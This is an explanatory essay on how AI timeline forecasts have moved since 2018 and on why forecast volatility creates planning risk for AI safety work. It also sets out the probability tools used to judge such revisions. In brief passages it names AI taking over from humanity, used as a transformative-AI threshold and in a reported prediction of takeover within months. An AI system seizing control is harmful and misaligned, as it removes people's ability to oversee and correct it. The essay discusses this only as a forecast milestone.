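# Changing AI Timelines as a Planning Risk for AI Safety

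## Forecast dates, plans built on them, and what volatility means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, use these forecasts to decide which projects are worth starting. A patch to an existing system may take weeks, a law some years and a new field of research a decade, so anyone choosing among them needs some idea of how much time there is. Since 2020, some prominent forecasts have moved by a decade or more, mostly towards earlier dates, with a partial reversal in 2025.

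Changes in forecast dates may themselves cause harm. A plan built around one expected date can stop making sense when that date changes, and this can happen several times before anyone learns the true date. Judging how serious this weakness is requires defining a few terms that people tend to use loosely.

### What a timeline is a forecast of

Two forecasters who name different years may be predicting different events. The most common label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work, but forecasters draw the line in different places. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from the valley but has no sharp edge up close. For planning, he prefers the threshold of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change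 civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with human ones, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and because changes on that scale would disrupt any work still under way.

Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario about the rapid automation of AI research. His main milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also dates an earlier step, the "superhuman AI researcher", when an AI company would do better with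 automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists other events people might be counting down to, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments imposed a long pause and the milestone came late, the forecast would not have been wrong, but a planner who had overlooked that assumption would have been misled.

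### Reading a distribution of dates

Nobody can know what year advanced AI will arrive, so a timeline should be a probability distribution, with a share of the total probability for each possible date. The distribution usually has a long right tail, a thin stretch of probability that runs decades into the future. This is partly because advanced AI cannot arrive earlier than today, while nothing comparable limits how late it can arrive. Uncertainty about the pace of progress also lengthens the tail. If ten years of work remain at the present pace, doubling the pace brings the date forward by five years, but halving it pushes the date back by ten.

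The mode of such a distribution is the most likely year, where the curve peaks. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, so the event has a one-in-five chance of falling outside it. When the right tail is long, the median usually comes later than the mode.

Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI early, but his forecast for top-expert-dominating AI, as Ord reported it in March 2026, was wide. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He thinks almost everyone should hold a distribution of roughly this shape, because well-informed people from different fields still disagree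 and a narrow forecast leaves very little chance that the others are more accurate.

A listener who hears only the median loses most of this. In March 2026 "four years" was a fair statement of Kokotajlo's median, and Ord expects that nearly everyone would take it to mean something between three and five years. He divides the same distribution by US presidential term (the running total in the last column is simple addition):

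| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | – |

A window of three to five years from March 2026 lies wholly inside the term that begins in January 2029. The chance of arrival in that window was therefore below 35%, so a planner who prepared only for it would have had more than a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong time. Conditions would also differ between terms. If arrival came in 2028, today's president and leading AI companies would probably still be in place. Ord points out that by 2035 the government, the companies and the core technology could all have changed.

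Comparing different summary figures, such as a mode and a median, can also exaggerate how much a forecaster's view has changed. Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while his team was writing *AI 2027*. They left the story's timeline unchanged because 2027 was still his mode and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* admitted, because changing it would be annoying. When the group issued new forecasts around the turn of 2026, the Washington Post compared his old mode with his new median. The Guardian and others compared the old mode with the output of a computer model with every input at its middle value. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the like-for-like medians as 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a move of about two and a half years. Starting from the mode of 2027 makes the move look about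 a year longer.

### Uncertainty, error and volatility

Someone who calls a timeline forecast unreliable may mean that it gives a wide range of dates, that it is wrong, or that it keeps changing. A forecast can have any one of these properties without the others.

Uncertainty is how wide a range of dates a forecast covers at a given time. Anyone looking at Kokotajlo's graph in March 2026 could see his uncertainty without knowing what he had thought a year earlier.

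Error is the gap between the forecast and what happens. One outcome is seldom enough to judge a forecast that covers a wide range of dates. In March 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 72% chance that January 2029 would pass without top-expert-dominating AI, so that outcome alone would not show that he was wrong, though many people will say it does. Checking many forecasts together is more informative. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored several groups of forecasters, and himself, against 18 months of progress. Most had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares influential forecasts, including *AI 2027*, with data on how people use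 AI inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He and Todd disagree partly because Naam distrusts benchmark tests as a guide to messy work. Neither makes a claim about how often the forecasts will change next year.

Volatility is the size and frequency of revisions to a forecast. A revision is a change in the forecast between two dates on which the forecaster stated it.

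A hypothetical example shows why volatility needs its own name. Two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both start in January 2026 with the distribution in the table. Each heads an institute that can run only one programme at a time, either a three-year course to train safety researchers or emergency measures that would be ready within months. Both choose the course because, on their shared forecast, it has a 72% chance of finishing before the AI arrives.

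Anna's world has no warning signs, so until the AI appears, she learns only that it has not appeared yet. Her forecast still changes. If she reaches January 2029 without the AI, she removes the 28% she had given to earlier dates and rescales the rest. That gives 49% for the next four years, 18% for the four after that and 33% for later, and her median moves from about 2030 to early 2033. But she could have worked out all these changes on the first day. They give her no reason to drop the course, because every month without the AI raises the chance that she will finish in time.

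Ben gets strong news every few months. In the summer of 2026, a startling result raises his estimate of the chance of arrival before January 2029 to 60%. The course has only a 40% chance of finishing in time, so he closes it and turns to the emergency measures. By the spring of 2027, progress has stalled and his estimate has fallen to 15%. The course looks attractive again, but if he restarted it now, it would finish in 2030.

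Anna's and Ben's forecasts were identical on the first day, so they were equally wide and will prove equally right or wrong whenever the AI arrives. Only Ben then got news that gave him reason to change his plan. That news was worth having, since he could have ignored it and done exactly what Anna did. His trouble came from responding to each piece of news with a programme that was slow to build and costly to drop.

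Real forecasters look much more like Ben. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised its researchers. Five days later Lifland and colleagues put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In March Kokotajlo had put the chance of its arrival by January 2029, a year later than that cutoff, at 28%, though the two figures may not rest on the same assumption about slowdowns. Even the team's most aggressive model forecast, less than three months old at the time, had given a chance of under 4% to an AI-driven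 acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report.

The new figures could change again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report. Even thezvi, who agrees with the direction of the change, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

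### Lead time, switching cost and plans tied to a date

How much harm a revised forecast does depends on the plan, particularly its lead time and switching cost. Lead time is the time between deciding to start a measure and having it work. Switching cost is what the planner loses by changing the plan, through abandoned work, delay, broken agreements and damaged credibility.

Suppose a couple want to marry when the bride's sister comes home from a job abroad. The hall they like needs nine months' notice, which is its lead time. The sister's employer first says she will return in June, then the following March, then August. Each change brings switching costs: the couple lose a deposit, reprint the invitations and apologise to guests who have bought flights, and by the third date some guests no longer believe the invitations. None of these changes would disrupt a dinner at home, which takes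 an afternoon to prepare. If the employer suddenly said she would return in four months, the news would come too late to book the hall.

AI safety measures differ in how long they take and how hard they are to change. In his Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first outline until readers have acted on it. Founding a research field or rising through a government department also takes years. Changing the year in which *AI 2027* is set would have been only a very small annoyance, though that helped to keep it in 2027. A laboratory that closes a research programme may lose the people who knew how to run it.

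A plan is tied to a date if it works only when transformative AI arrives near that date. A plan can have a deadline without being tied to an arrival date, such as a study that an institute must publish by June but that may be just as useful whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. Planners can test a plan by moving the assumed arrival date several years in each direction and checking whether the plan would still achieve anything worthwhile. thezvi applies this test to 2027. He thinks a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it expects the crucial events in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

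Some plans depend on an arrival date that nobody has written down. If a campaign relies wholly on friendships within the present US administration, and its gains would lapse when that administration leaves office, it is a bet on arrival before January 2029, which had a 28% chance on Kokotajlo's March 2026 figures. Placing graduates in junior government posts in the hope that they will be senior by 2040 is a bet on late arrival. Public warnings can also become tied to a date. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people who heard of *AI 2027* will dismiss its authors, although they offered the year as an illustration, never as a confident prediction.

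## How far AI timeline forecasts have moved since 2018

A planner who adopted Kokotajlo's median date for AGI in 2018 and updated it as he did would have planned for about 2070, then 2050, 2030, 2027, the end of 2030 and the middle of 2029. Few forecasters have left such a full record. In January 2026, AI Futures Project collected his past medians and those of his colleague Eli Lifland from public statements and survey answers. A third long series comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public into a community median.

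| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Metaculus, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – | – |
| Late 2020 | 2030 | – | about 50 years away |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | – |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | April 2030 |
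| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | July 2032 |
| October to November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| March to April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | September 2032 |

In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported only that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, so the last entry for each is calculated by subtracting that shift from the previous median.

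### What the two forecasters were dating

Lifland, who compiled the list, estimated the medians in Kokotajlo's first two entries. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. Lifland guessed that these odds meant medians of around 2070 and 2050. But someone who gives 40% by 2040 could have a median of 2045 or 2070, depending on how they spread the other 60%. The twenty-year difference between the two entries therefore depends on Lifland's guess about the years after 2040 as well as on the ten-point rise.

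In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave even odds that the "point of no return", when human decisions stop mattering, would come by 2030. That point could come before or after AGI, so it is impossible to say exactly how far his AGI forecast moved that year. It must have moved a long way, because he later said his median in August 2021 was about 2029. His figures from then on are roughly comparable, and his median moved by only two years between August 2021 and January 2025.

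Lifland's first entry is also a weak basis for comparison. His 2060 is for transformative AI, and he took it more or less from Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Lifland was then wary of shorter forecasts because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety would lean towards them. By July 2022 he gave about 20% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The two figures for 2036 make a firmer comparison because they refer to the same year, and by that measure his estimate somewhat less than doubled.

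The small changes near the end of the table may only reflect rounding. When a forecaster named only a year, Lifland plotted the forecast at the middle of that year. As a result, Kokotajlo's median on the group's graph moves about five months later between November 2025, when he was saying "around 2030", and January 2026, when he said December 2030. Lifland's moves six months earlier over the same period, from 2035 to January 2035. Neither man necessarily changed his mind. Measuring from the year in the title of *AI 2027* would add more movement that never happened, because that year was a mode, not a median.

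The two columns also come from colleagues, so movement in the same direction is weaker evidence than it would be from two strangers. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 in February 2025 was mostly due to an argument that Lifland was helping to develop. Lifland thinks his move to 2035 in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Their medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Most of that change was in Lifland's forecast, and some of it probably came from one forecaster learning from people like the other.

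### The Metaculus median

Metaculus forecasters are predicting a different event, the arrival of a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine. The system must also answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a model car from the instructions. A system could do all of this and still be worse than top experts at much of their work, while one that beat the experts at every desk job might be unable to build the car. The dates in this column can therefore be compared with one another but not with the dates beside them.

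On 22 December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 1 January 2032. Two months later, it had moved 21 months earlier. By August 2025 it had moved 27 months later, to July 2032, and by the end of October it was June 2033. The October figure was displayed alongside a related question that Anthony (2020) had posed on the site. The median was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus's list of AGI questions. Between December 2024 and March 2026, the median moved back and forth by a total of more than five and a half years, for a net change of eight months. It may also have moved between these readings.

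The crowd's membership also changed. The question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024 and 1,741 the following August, when Metaculus showed a median of July 2032. The around 300 additional forecasters could have shifted the median even if none of the earlier ones had revised their forecasts. These shifts were also small compared with the crowd's uncertainty. In December 2024, the middle half of its distribution ran from July 2027 to April 2043, and every later median fell well inside that range. A plan based on the whole range would have needed little change, even though the median took four different values in ten months.

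### Surveys of researchers and experts

The best-known change by a single forecaster outside the AI Futures Project is Ajeya Cotra's. In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that compared the computation needed to train a transformative AI with estimates for the human brain and for evolution, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she published an update that moved it to about 2040. The two dates can be compared almost directly because the same person was forecasting much the same event. Lifland names Cotra's update as one possible reason for moving his own forecast to 2038.

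Surveys reach more people, but they are harder to compare over time. AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Some of that shift may reflect a change in who was surveyed, since the 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues.

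The wording of the question affected forecasts far more than the passing year did. In 2023 AI Impacts asked other respondents a similar-sounding question about when machines would be able to take over every human occupation completely. They gave even odds by 2116, which is 69 years later than the answer about tasks and a gap about five times the size of the year's change. Comparing one survey's answer about tasks with another's answer about occupations could therefore make forecasts appear to shift a lot in either direction.

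AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. Todd reports one result, a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In his view, AI seems to have done this in September 2026, though mathematicians had not yet formally validated the proof. The figure helps show how researchers judged progress in mathematics, but it does not continue the series of earlier forecasts, 2060 and 2047, because it dates a different achievement. It was also nearly two years old when Todd quoted it, so a reader in October 2026 could easily have mistaken it for researchers' current view.

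The most distant date among these surveys comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose panel included AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, just after Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to about mid-2029. Much of the two-decade gap is real disagreement, but some of it comes from the question the survey asked.

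The institute's milestone requires an AI that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date is the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and they could agree some time after it first appears. Kokotajlo's milestone is also demanding, but it has no price limit and does not depend on a panel's agreement.

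However, the question's conditional form makes the panel's date look earlier than it is. The experts gave 2050 as their median on the assumption that the panel reaches agreement before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. An ordinary median is the year by which the overall chance of agreement reaches 50%, which corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional distribution. That year falls in the late 2050s if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is more comparable to the medians in the table above.

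The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has no earlier AGI date to compare with its median expert forecast of 2050, so it can't show whether that forecast has moved. The only question the institute had repeated at that point was how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. This is a cleaner comparison than any of the researcher surveys because the same people answered the same question twice, and it shows a modest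 move towards greater expected impact.

### When the model changes

Forecasts can change because forecasters rebuild the models behind them. The *AI Futures Model*, a computer model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025, predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models the group had published with *AI 2027*. Much of the difference came from the new model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before coding is fully automated.

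Lifland and Kokotajlo treated model output as one input among several. In April 2025 the two versions of the old model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the chance that the model was flawed or incomplete. In November 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2033 to 2035 after seeing early results from the new model. In January 2026 his forecasts still differed from the new model's, with a date about a year and a half later for automated coding and about a year and a half earlier for AGI.

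Comparing a model's date with a person's can therefore easily give the wrong size for a revision. Comparing the models' outputs has a smaller problem, because the group had replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. The shift of three to five years reflected a real change in how the group reasoned, and a planner would have been mistaken to read it as evidence that AI progress had slowed by that much.

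The group changed its model again in the summer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) no longer relied only on the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate when coding will be automated. It added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on the leading AI company's revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasters' medians moved by only about half a year despite the changes to the model.

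Under the same update, forecasts from August 2026 onwards assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the forecasters had not been clear about whether they were allowing for governments or companies to slow it down. A forecaster who stops allowing for a slowdown will report an earlier date without having learnt anything about the technology. This could explain a small part of the difference between forecasts made before and after the change.

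### From April to November 2026

For 2026, forecasts of the automated coder are the best ones to compare over time, because the group used one definition throughout. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company that had it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecaster | Turn of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
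| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Over eight months, both medians moved about two years earlier, but the forecasters differed widely in how certain they were. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who published a forecast with them for the first time, had a median of January 2029 and an interval that reached 2050.

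The November update concerned later milestones. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030, and in a post that thezvi quotes he moved it to 2027. Kokotajlo had given that milestone even odds of arriving before 2029, and now he too thought it likely in 2027. For AGI, Lifland and colleagues gave only a range of 35–65% for arrival before 2028. A forecaster at 50%, the middle of that range, would have a median at the end of 2027, roughly a year and a half earlier than Kokotajlo's in April. A forecaster at the lower end would have a later median, but we can't tell from the range how much later. The November update therefore clearly moved the AGI forecast earlier, but the table should not give an exact number of years for the change.

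Other people's forecasts moved in the same direction that autumn, though they are less well documented. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in October that AGI was two to three years away. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might come around 2030. In calendar years, his forecast moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029. But The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) notes that other outlets attributed different forecasts to him earlier in the year, some of them longer. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to treat each interview as a new forecast.

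DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. His case is unusual because he had already given even odds of AGI by 2028 in 2011, while the forecasts of Lifland and the Metaculus crowd have moved by decades.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also made new predictions that month, including that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover is a different event from AGI, so his prediction can't be added to any of the series above. thezvi doubted that the superhuman AI researcher would come in 2027, but wrote that he would be surprised if nothing close to it appeared by the end of 2028, unless people slowed development down. That suggests a median some time in 2028. Naam was disputing the short forecasts in the same weeks, so not everyone shared in the autumn's shift.

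### Who moved by a decade

Several forecasters' timelines came forward by a decade or more over particular periods. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. His starting point of 2060 was borrowed, but even measured from his July 2022 median of 2050, the move was 19 years. The Metaculus crowd's median moved from around 2070 in 2020 to 2030 in February 2025. Cotra's timeline came forward by about a decade between 2020 and 2022. The AI Impacts respondents' timeline came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though there is doubt about who answered.

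How far Kokotajlo's forecast has moved depends on the starting date. His median moved about 22 years earlier between early 2020 and April 2025, but nearly all of that shift happened before the end of 2020. A planner who began following him in 2021 would have seen his median move by less than four years in either direction through April 2026. Legg's forecast has not moved much, and Hassabis's recent statements amount to a shift of a few years at most. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given no earlier forecast, so its movement can't be measured.

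After early 2025, forecasts moved later and then earlier again. The earliest dates of that period were Kokotajlo's 2027 in January 2025, Metaculus's April 2030 in February and Lifland's 2031 in April. By the following winter all three had moved later, by about three and a half years for Kokotajlo, four for Lifland and a little over three for Metaculus. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates then moved about a year and a half earlier by April 2026, and earlier still in November. The Metaculus date moved only nine months earlier and had hardly changed further by July.

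These swings are small compared with the earlier drop, but large compared with the time left before the forecast dates. Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away in April 2025, nearly five years away in January 2026, and a little over three years away again in April 2026. Over the same period, Lifland's went from about six years away to nine, then back to about seven. Going by Kokotajlo's median, a three-year training course would have been barely feasible if started in April 2025, but would have had almost two years to spare if started in January 2026 and almost none if started in April 2026.

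## How much revision a sound forecaster should expect

A forecaster who never revised her timelines would be ignoring the news, though swings like Kokotajlo's in 2025 and 2026 can look like incompetence. Probability theory gives some help in telling healthy revision from excessive revision, because it limits how a sound forecaster's probabilities can move. "Sound" here means only that she starts with consistent probabilities and updates them correctly on new evidence, so she may still be wrong about AI. The limits are much looser for median dates, which most people use to state their timelines.

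### Probabilities have no predictable drift

A sound forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but expects that in a year, averaging over everything she might learn, she will put the chance at 50%. She should say 50% now, because she already has her reason for expecting the rise.

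A sound forecaster can still often predict the direction of her next change. In an essay on how beliefs about AI risk ought to change, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. There is a 99% chance that her confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. When AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April 2026, it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. That promise was coherent. If it had instead promised that its probability of AGI by 2030 would rise on average, it would have shown that the probability was already too low.

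The same rule limits how large a change a forecaster can expect. Carlsmith says nobody should think there is more than a one-in-x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. If a forecaster at 10% had more than a one-in-five chance of reaching 50%, her average future probability would be above 10% even if every other outcome took her to zero. Kokotajlo's 28% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by January 2029 was therefore consistent with up to a 56% chance of one day reaching 50%. In November, his group put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%. His own March figure for that earlier deadline must have been lower than 28%. If it was 15%, a rise to 50% should have had at most a 30% chance, so it would be surprising but not a sign of bad forecasting.

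Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. He had published a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which together implied a risk of about 8% if such AI were built. He then realised that he would be far more worried than that when faced with machines that surpassed humans at science and strategy, so his 5% had been too low from the start. He thinks the mistake is common because a prediction has less emotional force than a working system. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried one.

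A planner can make the same mistake with timelines. If she was already confident that next year's models would be much better than this year's, their arrival on schedule gives her little reason to bring her AGI date forward. Carlsmith usually trusts his later reactions more than his earlier ones, because he has seen more by then. But he allows for exceptions, such as a person with a flying phobia who knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane. A forecaster who expects the next impressive release to frighten her therefore has to decide whether that fright will be evidence for a shorter timeline. If so, she should shorten her timeline now. Otherwise, she should plan to leave it unchanged.

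### Median dates drift as time passes

The martingale rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030, and to the expected date (the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities), but not to the median date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, and will learn next month which it is. Her median today is 2030. Next month it will be 2030 or 2050, with an average of 2038, so she should expect it to move eight years later on average. She can't remove this drift by announcing 2038 now, because 2038 isn't her median. Her expected date is 2038 now and will average 2038 next month, and her probability of arrival by 2030 is 60% now and will average 60% next month.

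The passage of time, which moved Anna's median later, causes a steadier drift. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster thinks AGI has a 6.7% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance of ten years without AGI is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so her median is the end of 2035. If 2026 passes without AGI, her median moves to the end of 2036. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the start of 2040, her median will still be ten years away. A listener who had heard only her medians might accuse her of pushing back her forecast to avoid being wrong, even though her estimate of the yearly chance had stayed the same.

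Her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 does fall, from 50% to 46% after one year without AGI and to 29% after five, because less time remains for it to arrive. The small fall in each year without AGI balances the 6.7% chance that AGI arrives that year and the probability jumps to 100%.

Few people could claim to know the yearly chance of AGI. For someone who doesn't, a year without AGI is also evidence that the chance is low, so her median date recedes faster than it would if she knew the chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains a forecasting report by Tom Davidson that starts from almost no knowledge of the yearly chance and uses Laplace's rule of succession. After N years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in N+2 for the next year. The chance of k more years without AGI is (N+1)/(N+k+1), which reaches one half when k is N+1. The median is ten years away after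 nine years without AGI and eleven years away after ten, so each additional year without AGI moves the median date two years later.

These sums cast doubt on a familiar complaint known as Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander discusses this law and compares AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys of researchers, which asked about 32 milestones such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Over those six years, the typical predicted date slipped by three years. Alexander places this halfway between Platt's Law and an ideal world in which predicted dates change only in response to news. But for a milestone that nobody has reached, a sound forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of reaching it would move the median date back by the full six years.

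Alexander has better evidence against the 2022 respondents. They predicted that AI would become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but his judges ruled that a program had reached that level in 2019. They also predicted that five tasks were four to ten years away, but the judges thought ChatGPT could do them three months after the survey. Many of the respondents seem to have chosen a number of years that sounded reasonable.

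Elapsed time explains only a little of the recent revisions. Kokotajlo's median moved two and a half years later over nine months, whereas assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival would have moved it only nine months later. Elapsed time also cannot explain a move to an earlier date, because ruling out dates that have passed can only push the median later.

### Comparing movement with learning

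If a forecaster keeps changing her mind and never becomes more certain, something is probably wrong. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*). They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability the forecaster gives the event. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

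The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the martingale rule, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later step, so the sum over any number of steps also averages zero.

A forecast that starts at 50% has uncertainty of 0.25, which falls to zero once everybody knows the answer, so its total movement along the way must average 0.25. A single jump from 50% to 100% contributes 0.5², or 0.25, while a ten-point change contributes 0.1², or 0.01. A sound forecaster who starts at 50% and moves ten points at a time should therefore expect to change her forecast 25 times before the matter is settled, with many of the changes undoing earlier ones.

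A hypothetical forecaster's probability of AGI by some date rises from 10% to 50%, falls to 35%, and returns to 50%. Her movement is 0.16 + 0.0225 + 0.0225, or 0.205. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.25, so the reduction is −0.16. She has moved a good deal and become less certain, which looks bad.

Yet a sound forecaster could produce exactly these numbers about 11% of the time. At 10%, she might be waiting for a result that will move her to either 50% or zero, and the move to 50% then has a 20% chance. From 50%, the next result might move her to either 35% or 100%, with a 77% chance of the move to 35%. From there she might move back to 50% or down to zero, with a 70% chance of the move to 50%. Multiplying the three chances gives 11%, which is too high to conclude from these numbers alone that a forecaster is unsound.

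A single forecast has to move far more than this before the movement is strong evidence that the forecaster is unsound. In the working version of their article, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that a sound forecaster who starts at 10% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. The invented forecaster reached only an eighth of that. For a start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin believe the true cutoff is about 1.31, which would take more than 130 changes of ten points to reach. A single forecast that moves too little is even harder to fault. If an event could happen on any day and never does, a sound forecaster's probability may fall to zero in steps too small to notice.

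The test becomes useful when it pools many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events made by 3,408 volunteers between 2011 and 2014. They found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting could explain this only if the volunteers' stated forecasts had differed implausibly from their beliefs. Some volunteers also seemed consistently prone to revising too much, since those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second.

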